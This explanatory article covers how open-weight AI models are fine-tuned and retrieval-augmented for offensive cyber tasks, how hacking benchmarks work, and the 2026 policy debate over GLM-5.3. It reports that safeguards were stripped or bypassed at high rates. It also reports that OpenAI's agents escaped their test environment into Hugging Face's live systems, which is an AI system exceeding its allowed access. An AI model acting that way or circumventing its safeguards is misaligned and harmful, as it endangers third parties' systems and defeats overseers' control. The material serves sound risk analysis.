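# Fine-tuning and retrieval augmentation of open-weight AI models for offensive cyber tasks

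## Open weights, further training, retrieval and how hacking ability is measured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers the model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Fine-tuning specialises a model by training it further on a narrower set of examples or tasks. Retrieval augmentation finds relevant documents and places them in the model's input. Many people use these methods for ordinary purposes, such as legal drafting or support for a minority language. The same methods can adapt a model to offensive cyber tasks: finding weaknesses in other people's software, exploiting them to gain access, and moving through a network. Researchers disagree about how much this adds to what the model could already do when it was released.

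### What a download permits

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, describes a scale of how openly developers share models. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next levels are a chat application, an API (an interface through which a customer's own software sends requests to the model), and an API through which customers can fine-tune a model that stays on the company's machines. After those comes releasing the weights. Most models called "open source" are only open-weight, but a few developers also publish the training data and code without restrictions on use, which is closer to what programmers mean by the term.

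Customers do not need open weights to fine-tune a model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that several published demonstrations of harmful fine-tuning used company-run services. A developer that runs such a service keeps control of the model. It can monitor requests, filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, ban accounts, and repair or withdraw the model. Someone with a downloaded copy can leave out the filters, which are separate software, and no one else sees how that person uses the model.

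The developer also cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model. Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads of that model a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A hosting site can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone else kept.

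The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also sees benefits in open weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, mentions that users can host a model privately without sending data back to a provider, adapt it to specific tasks, and rely on a base that no provider can alter or retire. A security team that may not send its employer's source code to an outside company has good reason to want these benefits, even though open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests.

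### Training changes the model, retrieval changes what it reads

A developer first trains a model on an enormous amount of general text, which takes weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips. Any training after that is called post-training. Someone who downloads an open-weight model starts from a checkpoint, a saved version of the parameters, and so doesn't have to pay for the first stage, which is the most expensive.

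One way to train a model further is to collect good answers to the kind of task in question and adjust the model's parameters so that its output moves closer to them. For hacking tasks, a useful example is often a trajectory, a record of one attempt that includes the model's reasoning, its actions and their results. The examples may come from people or from a stronger model. Researchers call the method distillation when they come from a stronger model. Bengio and colleagues describe teams that fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art model. Because distillation needs a model that already has the skill, it is better suited to spreading ability to other models than to improving the best ones.

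Reinforcement learning does not need worked answers. The model attempts a task, a checker tests whether the attempt succeeded, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. A program must be able to mark the tasks reliably, and the model must solve them at least occasionally, because training has little to reinforce if almost every attempt fails. Many hacking exercises suit this method well because a program can check whether the model obtained the secret.

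Retrieval augmentation does not change the model's parameters. A search program finds passages that seem relevant in a store of documents and adds them to the text that the model reads before it acts. This is useful because the store can hold a description of a flaw published yesterday, long after the model's training ended. However, the model still has to make use of what it reads, and a description of a flaw is of little help to a model that cannot understand the flawed program.

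Nearly every experiment also uses a scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which it can run a command, read the result and try something else. A scaffold does not change the model's parameters either. An experimenter who fine-tunes a model and improves its scaffold at the same time cannot tell which change raised the score.

### Making a model willing and making it able

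People who train a model further for harmful use may aim to make it comply with harmful requests or to make it more skilled in a particular field. The first aim involves undoing refusal training, which developers usually use to teach models to decline such requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss, treats the two aims separately. "Willing" and "able" are shorthand for the two results, though "willing" does not imply that the model wants anything.

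A single score can mix up a model's willingness to answer with its ability. On one set of written questions about biological threats, gpt-oss as released scored zero because it declined to answer. After further training, it scored above the human expert baseline, but a good part of the rise came from its no longer refusing. Wallace and colleagues therefore also tested a version that no longer refused but had no extra training in biology. The gap between that version and the fully trained one is the better measure of added skill. If a study of cyber ability doesn't include such a version, readers need to know how often the original model refused.

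The second aim need not involve any bad intention, because most hacking skills are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Suppose a program sets aside room for a name of twenty letters and never checks whether the user typed more. A maintainer who notices this while reading the code can add the missing check, but an attacker can find it the same way and may be able to use it to break in. Training a model to spot such mistakes for maintainers therefore also trains it to spot them for intruders. Wallace and colleagues allow for the possibility that dangerous ability arises as a by-product of training in ordinary security skills.

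Defensive and offensive work overlap in more than finding flaws. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) argue in *ExploitGym* that building a working exploit, a means of turning a flaw into unauthorised access, helps defenders judge how severe the flaw is and which repair to make first. It also reduces the expertise an attacker needs. This makes refusal training harder, because legitimate and malicious requests may use the same words.

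### Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges

An attacker typically picks a target and studies it, finds a weakness, builds a way to exploit it, gets in, maintains access, and then pursues the goal of the intrusion, such as stealing data. Most tests of AI models cover one part of this sequence.

The capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is the oldest of the common tests. It is a security exercise in which the player must obtain a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers, Ghanem (2025) explains that CTFs are useful because a program can grade the answer by comparing two strings, and because hundreds of people have tried the same puzzles in public competitions, which provides human performance to compare against. But those people also post their solutions online, so a model may have seen the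 answer in its training text or may look it up during the test. When Wallace and colleagues gave their model a web browser, they first had to block the sites that carried solutions.

CTF competitions also vary widely in difficulty. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI system that placed in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level competition, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a professional one. A claim that a system can solve CTFs is therefore not very informative without the name of the competition.

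Even hard capture-the-flag exercises omit most of what surrounds a real intrusion. According to Ghanem, they run almost entirely on Linux servers, in networks so simple that every machine can connect to every other. They contain few false leads, and defensive monitoring is rare, so clumsy players can usually make noise without consequence. The exercise also ends when the player obtains the flag, whereas a real thief would still have to get the data out. Organisers leave out some of this work because it is dull, but Ghanem suspects that the dull parts are among the bottlenecks most worth measuring.

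Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where testers can run multi-step attacks, restore some of this. One that AISI uses, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. It requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Testers can measure partial success by counting the steps a model completes. But if a model stalls at step 11, the count alone doesn't show whether it lacks the hacking skill for step 12 or has lost track of a long task.

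The institute's ranges also begin after the attacker has gained a foothold, so they do not test whether a model can break in. In February 2025 Ghanem said that the ability to avoid a monitoring system was probably the first thing worth checking. In July 2026 the ranges still had no active defenders, no defensive tooling and no penalty for setting off an alert. A model that completes such a range has shown that it can link the steps of an attack in a network that nobody is monitoring.

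### CyberGym and ExploitBench

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that uses 1,507 flaws that once existed in working software, from 188 open-source projects, whereas the flaws in a CTF are planted. The model receives a short description of a known flaw and the program's code from before the repair, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. A grader then checks that this input crashes the old version but not the repaired one, which rules out inputs that happen to trigger a different flaw. Security experts need about five hours for a task of this kind. Developers of both closed models (Claude) and open-weight models (Kimi, GLM) have reported scores on the benchmark.

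A CyberGym score is a limited guide to real attacks for two reasons. The benchmark covers memory-handling flaws, mostly in C and C++ programs, so it leaves out stolen passwords, badly configured servers and most faults in web applications. The main version of the task also gives the model a description of the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. Discovering flaws is a separate but related ability, and AI agents found 34 previously unknown ones during the project. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), covers discovery, reproduction and repair together, on 920 flaws.

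CyberGym tests only whether a model can make a program crash. An attacker usually wants the program to keep running and do something its owner never intended, and getting from a crash to that point can take most of the effort. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets towards that goal. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs, with the normal protections switched on. The grader checks for 16 capabilities in five tiers, from lowest to highest: reaching the faulty code, making it misbehave, gaining limited control over memory inside V8's protective enclosure, extending control beyond the enclosure, and running code of the attacker's choosing. A model cannot pass by merely claiming success, because the grader sets new random challenges for the memory capabilities at each check and confirms the others by running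 the submission.

The ladder showed a gap that a pass-or-fail test for crashes would have missed. In May 2026 the eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and often caused crashes. Only GPT-5.5 went on to run code of its own choosing, and it did so on just one flaw, using OpenAI's own scaffold. With the testers' plainer scaffold, it stopped just short. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not public, ran code of its own choosing on 18 of the 41 flaws.

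OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reported that Astra, a newer OpenAI model, had scored 100% on the same test. The test can therefore no longer measure improvement among the strongest models, though it can still separate weaker ones, including most that someone might fine-tune at home. OpenAI also worried that material about these public flaws might have entered the training data, a problem known as contamination, and assembled a fresh set of 20 V8 flaws from the summer of 2026.

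ExploitBench gives the model both the flaw and the official fix, which a skilled reader can use to work out what was wrong. This matches the days or weeks after a vendor publishes a fix, before everyone has installed it. It does not test whether a model can find a flaw nobody has reported. The engine runs outside a full browser, so there is no victim to lure to a web page and no security team to respond. ExploitGym, a separate benchmark, gives the model an input that already triggers the flaw, withholds the fix by default, and lets testers switch individual defences on and off. Standard defences cut the success rate substantially, but not to zero.

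### Counting repeated attempts

A model's results can vary between attempts at the same task, so its score depends on how many tries the tester allows. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. Wallace and colleagues used twelve attempts for their CTF results.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 0.9, and fails twelve times running with probability 0.9^12, or about 0.28. Its chance of at least one success is therefore

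1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72.

The same model can look weak at pass@1, which allows one attempt per task, and rather strong at pass@12, which allows twelve. The difference between one team's pass@1 and another team's pass@12 therefore mostly reflects the number of attempts.

Measured curves rise more slowly than this because a pass@1 of 10% across a set of tasks rarely means a 10% chance on every task. If a model has a 50% chance on each of 20 tasks and no chance on another 80, its pass@1 across all 100 is still 10%. After twelve attempts it will almost certainly have solved all 20 but none of the rest, so its pass@12 is about 20%, not the 72% the simple formula gave. Whenever tasks vary in difficulty, the true curve lies below the one calculated from the average.

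Wallace and colleagues allowed for this with an adjusted formula, here written as a proportion:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the estimated chance of success on one attempt and α describes how similar attempts are to one another. When α is 1, the formula is the independent case above. If p is 10% and α is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, twelve attempts give about a 31% chance of success. When they fitted the formula to gpt-oss on professional-level CTFs, they estimated that it would take 367 attempts to reach 75%. Even that may be too few, because the formula approaches 100% as attempts accumulate and so assumes that every task can eventually be solved, which may not be true.

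An attacker can make hundreds of attempts unnoticed when searching a downloaded copy of a program for flaws, but on a live system each failure may be visible. If each attempt had a 5% chance of raising an alarm, twelve attempts would have about a 46% chance of raising at least one. Wallace and colleagues expect that needing so many attempts would deter attackers who are trying to stay undetected.

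## Three views of the risk from adaptable open models

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym in Z.ai's own tests, ahead of the leading American models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities, and acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used it after release.

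The existing disagreement about open weights now focused on a single model. Some see releasing such weights as a lasting danger, because nobody can recall or monitor the copies and anyone can improve them. Others think one more downloadable model adds little to what attackers already have, so trouble will grow gradually. A third group says defenders need strong models they can run and adapt themselves.

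Many of the participants also have a commercial interest in the debate. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants American companies to build more open models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open ones. Their factual claims therefore need checking, but their arguments may still be sound.

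### Copies that nobody can recall

AISI says that releasing the weights of a highly cyber-capable model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A developer cannot correct or withdraw weights once they are published, yet it must decide whether to release them before anyone has had much time to learn what other people can do with the model. AISI also says that people can remove safeguards from open weights quickly and cheaply.

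AISI's tests found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI treats this gap as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can repair their systems before attackers get something comparable without the same safeguards. It does not suggest that withholding weights keeps a capability scarce permanently, but on its reasoning an early release takes away months of repair time that no later decision can restore.

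Developers usually test a model as it stands on release day and report a score, but attackers can keep improving it afterwards. In *The "Bubble" of Risk*, Boyi Wei, a doctoral student at Princeton, therefore proposes measuring the full range of capabilities an attacker could reach from that starting point with a given computing budget. The release-day score is one point inside this bubble, and the budget determines the bubble's size. Hacking suits this kind of improvement, as it suits reinforcement learning, because success is easy to check. Wei puts yearly ransomware takings at more than $1 billion, enough to make spending on computing worthwhile.

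The argument also applies to closed models. Wei lists five ways to improve a hacking agent, including letting it try again, and only one changes the model's parameters. A customer of a closed model could use several of the others, and Wei counts fine-tuning services and repeated queries as enlarging the bubble too. The provider of a closed model can watch for such use and stop it, but an attacker with a downloaded copy is limited only by budget, and Wei's laboratory greatly improved one agent for about $36. Foreseeability of harm matters in American negligence law, and Wei suggests that the ease of a harmful modification may be better evidence of it than a single test score.

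Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned about the coming release in a post titled *The Defender's Window*, two or three days after Z.ai's announcement. He wrote that open-weight models from various companies were now only a few months behind the frontier in hacking ability, and that the latest, due at the end of August, seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman doesn't name the model, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* confirms that the post links to GLM-5.3, and describes his warning as a specific, dated prediction that almost nobody noticed.

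The date is specific, but the prediction is hard to judge right or wrong because "accelerate" could describe anything from slightly busier security teams to a wave of crippling attacks. Brockman does not ask Z.ai or anyone else to withhold weights. Most of the post advises companies to give their security teams an AI agent, test the most exposed systems first, and work through the list of known flaws. Brockman tried this on a personal website, where one of OpenAI's public models found 13 issues in about fifteen minutes and fixed them over the following hour. Brockman suggests that AI may eventually favour defenders, since developers can train models to write secure code and to prove mathematically that a program has no flaw of a given kind. The worry is that attackers may get the tools before most organisations have used them.

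Anthropic's assessment was harsher. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. They grant that defenders can benefit too, but they can also point to the benefits of delaying wider access. Anthropic gave its own Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April 2026, and those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

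### An acceleration or a step change

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, thinks that warnings of this kind overstate the danger. His central claim is that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He says a leak would have been bad for society and caused more security incidents, but would have looked like an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a step change. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, dates the original post to 6 October, and Lambert (2026) reprinted the passage on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*.

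Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had, by every available measure, reached the level of ability that made Mythos Preview alarming. Anyone had been able to download it for more than a month, but there was little public evidence that much had changed. People who expected open models to cripple computer infrastructure had made a falsifiable prediction, and Lambert thought they were on course to be wrong.

The premise about ability is fairly well supported. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In July there was still room to doubt that any open model came close to the best closed ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a joint American and British government test of another Chinese open model, Kimi K3. The model failed to run code of its own choosing on any of ExploitBench's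 41 flaws, whereas the most capable closed models succeeded on an average of 20.

The inference from GLM-5.3 in September back to Mythos Preview in April is weaker. Defenders had almost five months in between, and some used Mythos Preview during that time to find flaws, so a quiet September may partly reflect their work. A leak in April would have given attackers the same tool when that work was just starting.

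A month without attributed attacks is also weak evidence, because investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used. Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cyber security policy, describes an exception in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). A lone hacker broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Researchers know this because they obtained the hacker's working files from a machine used to launch the attacks. A closed model's provider can also search its own records. When someone runs an open model at home, investigators may have neither the attacker's files nor a provider's records.

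Uren's case still gives the best support for the broader claim that open models add little to the help already available. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models. The hacker was not very skilled and gave vague instructions, and the closed models supplied much of the missing expertise. Across more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren blames this less on poor safeguards than on the difficulty of telling authorised security testing from crime without knowing who is asking. If closed models already help such a person, an open model adds less risk than it would if closed models had perfect safeguards.

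Uren adds that the same hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a local machine. This is a judgement, since nobody repeated the attacks with Qwen. Uren's conclusion is bleaker than Lambert's. Both doubt that restricting models will achieve much, but Uren expects everyone to have a Mythos-class model on their own computer, and wants governments to focus on tightening security in public and private systems.

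Lambert's autumn posts deal mostly with the release of capable weights and say little about what people might do to them later. In an earlier post, summarised in 4o4-ai's *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, Lambert objected to the assumption that downloading weights is enough to reproduce a model's real-world effectiveness, because the user also needs the computing power and tools to run it well. The same reasoning applies to further training. Someone with the money, data and engineers to turn a mediocre open model into a dangerous one may already have other ways to attack, and a better model may be available to everybody by the time they finish. Wei's $36 figure matters here because the argument gets weaker as training gets cheaper.

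By 30 October, a run of critical disclosures about widely used software, including GitLab, had led people to speak of "Black October", and thieves had stolen from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert still largely stood by the earlier post but was nervous about it, admitted to not being a cyber expert, and wrote, "I'm not sure fine is the right word". Lambert now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works. Readers who already expected a turbulent period might call that fine, but the word understates the change for anyone else.

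Lambert also checked whether anyone had predicted catastrophe. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos Preview in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe". Lambert considers both statements exaggerated. But Lambert's concession is close to the view of Brockman, who had predicted that GLM-5.3 would *accelerate* the threat, and Lambert's original post had also used the word "acceleration". The two may disagree about how much weight to give the same forecast.

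Lambert's remaining argument is that a flaw is only one part of an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site. This is a fair point about attacks in general, but the example doesn't support it much because criminals are already good at persuading people to click on links.

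### A shield that defenders can run themselves

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a help to defenders. The company wrote that an open world exposes its software to attack, so it "must also have an open shield". Alongside the model, it published a list of flaws its models had found. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the total as 2,436, in 269 open-source projects that included parts of the Linux kernel. Z.ai also offered to scan code for open-source maintainers with a GLM model. Volunteers write much of that software, anyone can search it for flaws, and few of its maintainers have a security budget.

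Zhipu had made a related argument in June, after the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both went offline for every customer. One day later, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), Zhipu declared that frontier intelligence should not be a privilege that a few people hold and can lose at any moment. Although Zhipu was using the episode to sell its own product, a bank that had built its defences around either model would indeed have lost them overnight through no fault of its own, whereas it could have kept using a downloaded model.

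Hugging Face, which hosts open models, bases its view partly on experience. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, closed American models refused to help with the investigation, and the company used GLM-5.2 instead. Its chief executive, Delangue (2026), agreed with Brockman's post in a reply, writing that defenders need much more capability from both company-run services and open models, and that the real danger is the imbalance of power, capability and resources between attackers and defenders. If attackers will get strong models anyway, through theft, deception or waiting a few months, then a restriction mostly affects people who obey it.

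Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, disputes that defenders gain as much as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* presents his view alongside Delangue's claim that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. If both had the same model, it would then help the gang first. This objection is weaker for a browser maker, which can send a repair to its users in days, than for a hospital, which may have to keep an old scanner running on software that nobody updates.

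Companies can also equip defenders without publishing weights. Brockman says that in 2026 OpenAI began giving its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. OpenAI's open letter *collective cyberdefense* asks AI companies to provide "responsible model access", along with money, training and practical help, for under-resourced operators of critical infrastructure. Z.ai itself gave vetted partners a two-week head start, so the dispute is partly about how long a head start should last and who gets one. Vetting works best for organisations the vetting company already knows. A volunteer maintainer in a country with poor relations with Washington may never pass, and those who do still depend on the provider. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that restriction could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and draw money and attention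 away from repairing the weak infrastructure that makes AI-assisted attacks so dangerous.

### The argument for teaching agents to hack

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed academic case for defenders having offensive AI, and predates GLM-5.3 by six months. It begins with the economics of crime. Building a tailored attack used to take scarce experts weeks or months, so criminals either concentrated on a few valuable targets or sent the same crude attack to thousands. An AI agent makes tailored attempts cheap enough that an attacker can profit even if almost all of them fail, so the agent does not need to be an expert.

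A simple inequality shows why. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, V the money a success brings in, and c the cost of an attempt. The attacker profits on average if

pV > c.

With an invented cost of $2 and an invented value of $5,000, one success in 2,500 attempts is enough to break even. But this leaves out two costs. Turning a break-in into money may take human work, which we can call h, and each attempt carries some expected loss r from getting caught or blocked. The condition becomes

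p(V − h) > c + r.

If h is $4,500 and r is $3, the attacker needs one success in 100. That is still a low success rate, but 25 times higher than before. Zhuo and colleagues assume that failures do not meaningfully constrain the attacker. They do expect agents to reduce h by reading a victim's documents and working out what is worth stealing or threatening to publish. Their economic premise is plausible, but its strength depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

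Zhuo and colleagues argue next that current safeguards cannot stop such an attacker. They consider five kinds: filtering the training data, training models to refuse, adjusting a model's internal representations, screening its outputs, and controlling who has access. Their argument is strongest for output screening and access control, which no longer apply when someone runs a model privately. It is less complete for data filtering. They say that hacking depends on general reasoning about code, which remains after a developer removes explicit examples of exploits, and that an agent can look up missing facts while it works. Both points are reasonable, but they show only that filtering has limits. Zhuo and colleagues accept that such safeguards might slow misuse temporarily. That delay may still be worth having if defenders use the time.

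They conclude from this that AI-driven attacks are inevitable and that defenders must learn to predict them by building offensive agents first. Security teams have long hired people to break into their systems, and using AI agents in the same way is a natural step. The claim of inevitability fits less well with a later part of the same paper, which lists reasons why training a good hacking agent is difficult: data on real attacks are scarce, models handle specialist tools badly, and unfamiliar systems keep appearing. If these obstacles hold attackers back, researchers who publish ways around them help attackers as well as defenders. The obstacles turned out to be less serious than they looked. In February, the best CyberGym score Zhuo and colleagues could report was 28.9%, and they described agents trained in security environments as "underexplored". By August, Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 in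 such environments and reported a score of 84.5%.

They propose that researchers build tests that cover a whole attack, train agents that can find unknown flaws, and govern those agents strictly. To govern them, developers would grade each version of an agent by its offensive skill and keep the strongest inside isolated and audited cyber ranges. They would use what those agents discover there to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws, and would release only the repair agents.

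The main objection to this plan is that Zhuo and colleagues rely on gating to keep their own offensive agents safe, after arguing that access controls fail because even gated models can leak or be replicated by others. If gating works, the case for restricting dangerous models in general is stronger than they allow. If it fails, their programme produces the most capable hacking agents anyone has deliberately trained, and some of those agents leak.

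Zhuo and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that a few audited laboratories may well guard a model better than a whole industry can, and that an occasional leak does less harm than routine publication. But the record of 2026 is discouraging. Brockman describes how a group of OpenAI's agents got through the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's live systems. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that such failures came from faulty test environments, which cybersecurity standards already several years old would have prevented. Containment is therefore achievable, but some of the richest laboratories in the world did not achieve it, and a university group running an offensive agent would probably have fewer people watching.

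Offensive and defensive agents also can't be separated as cleanly as the plan requires. A repair agent has to identify what makes code vulnerable, and someone who downloads it could try to retrain it for attack. It is unclear how easy that would be, but Zhuo and colleagues can hardly assume it would be hard, because they hold that attackers can cheaply undo a model's safety training.

The paper therefore supports only half of Z.ai's argument. It makes a serious case that defenders need agents able to attack, but it recommends keeping the strongest of those agents isolated, so a volunteer maintainer could not download them. That recommendation presumably conflicts with releasing GLM-5.3 two weeks after announcing it.

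### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much power a few companies should hold, but much of it would shrink if people agreed on certain facts.

One question is how much further training adds. It is most useful to compare the adapted model with the best model an attacker could already get, and OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss included comparisons of this kind. A weak model may improve a lot with training and still be less capable than one that anyone can download. Lambert's position becomes much harder to defend if people can routinely adapt an open model to outperform every other available model.

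Who can adapt an open model for cyberattacks depends on the resources required. If a useful gain takes a laboratory's engineers and thousands of purpose-built training environments, those able to achieve it are mostly governments and large companies, many of which have other means of attack. But if someone can achieve it in a weekend on a rented computer, AISI and Wei are right to treat every release as the start of a series of more dangerous models.

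Retrieval could make training matter less for both attackers and defenders. An agent that can look up a flaw during an attack may not need to have learned about it in training, which would weaken safeguards that rely on filtering the training data. A defender could connect the same model to private records of its own network, which an outsider does not have, and so might gain more from retrieval than an attacker.

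The case against release also depends on how easily people can undo safeguards. If a safeguard survived modification, a developer could publish a model's weights while withholding its most dangerous abilities, and the risk that AISI calls "irreversible" would be smaller. If people can remove every safeguard for a few dollars, a two-week delay to strengthen them provides little beyond two more weeks to prepare.

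The effect of adaptable open models on real attacks is the hardest fact to establish. Incident counts cannot measure it, because attackers were already using closed models and more people are now looking for flaws. Investigators would need to know which attacks would have failed, or never begun, without an adaptable open model. They would also need to know how many of the flaws defenders found with these models were later fixed, since finding a flaw improves security only if someone fixes it.

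## What further training by large developers has added

In August 2025 OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model, gpt-oss, better at hacking and found that further training made almost no difference. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that further training had more than doubled its model's score on a test of exploit writing. A published model is already about as good at hacking as anyone can make it if OpenAI's result is typical, but its score at release may be a poor guide to what it can become if Z.ai's is.

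### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In a worst-case fine-tuning test, a developer trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to publish it. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has a good system for reinforcement learning, can gather hacking exercises, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could do a lot of extra training on a published one. OpenAI simulated this attacker with the training software it uses for its own reasoning models, which is probably better than what most attackers have. Wallace and colleagues don't report what OpenAI's own run cost.

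OpenAI trained the model on 264 CTF challenges of high-school, university and unclassified difficulty, in subjects such as cryptography, forensics and web applications. It excluded professional-level challenges from training, because a model can do well on challenges it has practised without getting better at new ones. It also tested the model on five small cyber ranges, rating four easy and one medium. One of the ranges imitates an online shop spread over several machines. OpenAI had no human scores for the ranges but expected a security professional to complete all five.

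The trained model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. Both scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be well short of its "High" danger level for hacking. No model, including o3, completed any of the ranges without hints. Repeated attempts would have raised scores only slowly, as the study estimated that reaching 75% on the professional challenges would take 367 attempts.

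A gain within the confidence intervals may still be real, but the data are about as consistent with no improvement as with an improvement of a few points. Wallace and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the attempts at each challenge, so the intervals account for random variation between attempts but not for how the results might differ with another set of professional challenges. The results from the cyber ranges are even less informative, because when every model scores 0%, a trained model could have got further into a network than the original without scoring higher.

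The original gpt-oss never refused on the cyber tests, so removing refusals, which had greatly raised its biology scores, could not raise its cyber scores. Access to a web browser didn't help much. The team also tried distillation from a stronger internal model, and had gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps as it worked. Neither added more than four percentage points.

The model failed mostly by wasting time on slow commands, misjudging time limits, misusing its tools, overlooking hints, and dropping promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues class these as failures of general agentic skill, meaning the ability to complete long tasks with tools in any subject, rather than of hacking skill. They were not surprised that a few hundred hacking exercises added little, because gpt-oss had already had extensive training in general agentic skill.

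The diagnosis comes from watching what the model did and is fairly convincing. The suggestion that earlier training had left little to gain is weaker, because the team didn't test whether the same faults persisted after much more general practice.

OpenAI acknowledged other gaps in its work. Its training set was small and covered cryptography well, but included no real flaws that nobody had yet reported. Its scaffold gave the model little more than a browser and a terminal, although other researchers had done better with scaffolds that divide the work among several agents. OpenAI also thought that more training on general text might help. These gaps suggest that a determined attacker could have made gpt-oss more capable than OpenAI did.

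The study's cyber tests are also less informative about marginal risk than its biology tests. The team compared gpt-oss with three rival open-weight models on biology but only with o3, a closed model, on hacking, so the hacking results don't show how gpt-oss compared with what people could already download. Wallace and colleagues also caution about relying on marginal risk at all, because a long series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

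### What Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives 16 June 2026 as the release date of GLM-5.2. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 fifty-nine days later. According to Z.ai's documentation, the two share a base model, meaning the model as it stands after the initial training on general text, and all the improvement came from post-training. Z.ai published these scores:

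| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, two hours (tasks solved out of 869) | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, six hours (tasks solved out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

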